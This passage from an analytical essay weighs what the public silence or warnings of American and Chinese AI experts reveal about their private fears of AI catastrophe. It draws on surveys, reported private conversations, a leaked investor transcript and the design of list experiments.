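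In the United States, people who raise the alarm about AI usually risk their job, their reputation or a political fight. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 before warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Lin reports that President Trump called such warnings a "sick" conspiracy. Such pressures may also explain why many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. But Americans who speak out despite them can usually find a newspaper, a senator or a campaign group to help.

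### Silence and private belief

Two similar groups can look very different in public if speaking out is even modestly harder for one of them. Suppose half the AI experts in each country fear a catastrophe, and that a worried expert has a 20% chance of saying so publicly in the United States but only a 2% chance in China. One in ten American experts would then issue a warning, compared with one in a hundred Chinese experts, even though both groups were equally worried.

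Under those assumptions, a Chinese expert's silence should barely change our estimate of whether that expert is worried. If people who aren't worried never issue warnings, the chance that a silent expert is worried falls from 50% to about 49.5% for a Chinese expert and to about 44% for an American. A public warning is much more informative, unless the speaker had something to gain from it.

Silence doesn't show hidden alarm either. Showing it would require evidence from settings where people can speak more freely, and there is little of that. Anonymous surveys come closest. Zeng and Sun's results for respondents with academic honours are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese experts dismiss existential risk. But their survey had no comparable American group and no public answers to compare with the private ones.

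Accounts of private conversations differ. In April 2026, three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control over AI threatened both countries. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they report that they spoke privately with researchers, officials and people from industry and found a basis for structured dialogue, but they give no numbers and quote nobody. They had gone to China to promote cooperation, and people who attend such meetings may be unusually receptive or polite. Elmgren also co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

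Graylin spoke to people informally three months later and came away thinking that proposals built around loss of control would win little support. But several of his contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also thought cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse would have better prospects. This seems to fit the second row of the table above, which describes support for safety measures that wouldn't require China to stop. It could equally mean his contacts thought misuse was the larger danger.

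The engineers and safety specialists in Lin's reporting generally described loss of control as an American problem. One software entrepreneur would speak only anonymously because the subject was sensitive, but anonymity did not reveal widespread panic. People may still be careful with a foreign journalist who has promised to protect them. In *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, Angus repeats a more anxious remark from a WIRED article, in which a Chinese researcher compared the race to driving faster and faster as the road narrows and the fog thickens.

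Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng expressed a commitment to building AGI. This matches what Liang had said publicly two years earlier. The transcript is better evidence of Liang's ambition than of how Liang sees the risks, and someone seeking investment has reason to sound ambitious.

A list experiment lets survey researchers estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion without learning what any individual thinks. Half the participants see four statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow the development of frontier AI even if the United States does not." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of the second group probably agree with the sensitive statement. Asking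 a third group directly whether they agree with it would show how much people hold back. The method needs large samples, and nobody seems to have published a list experiment with AI researchers in either country.
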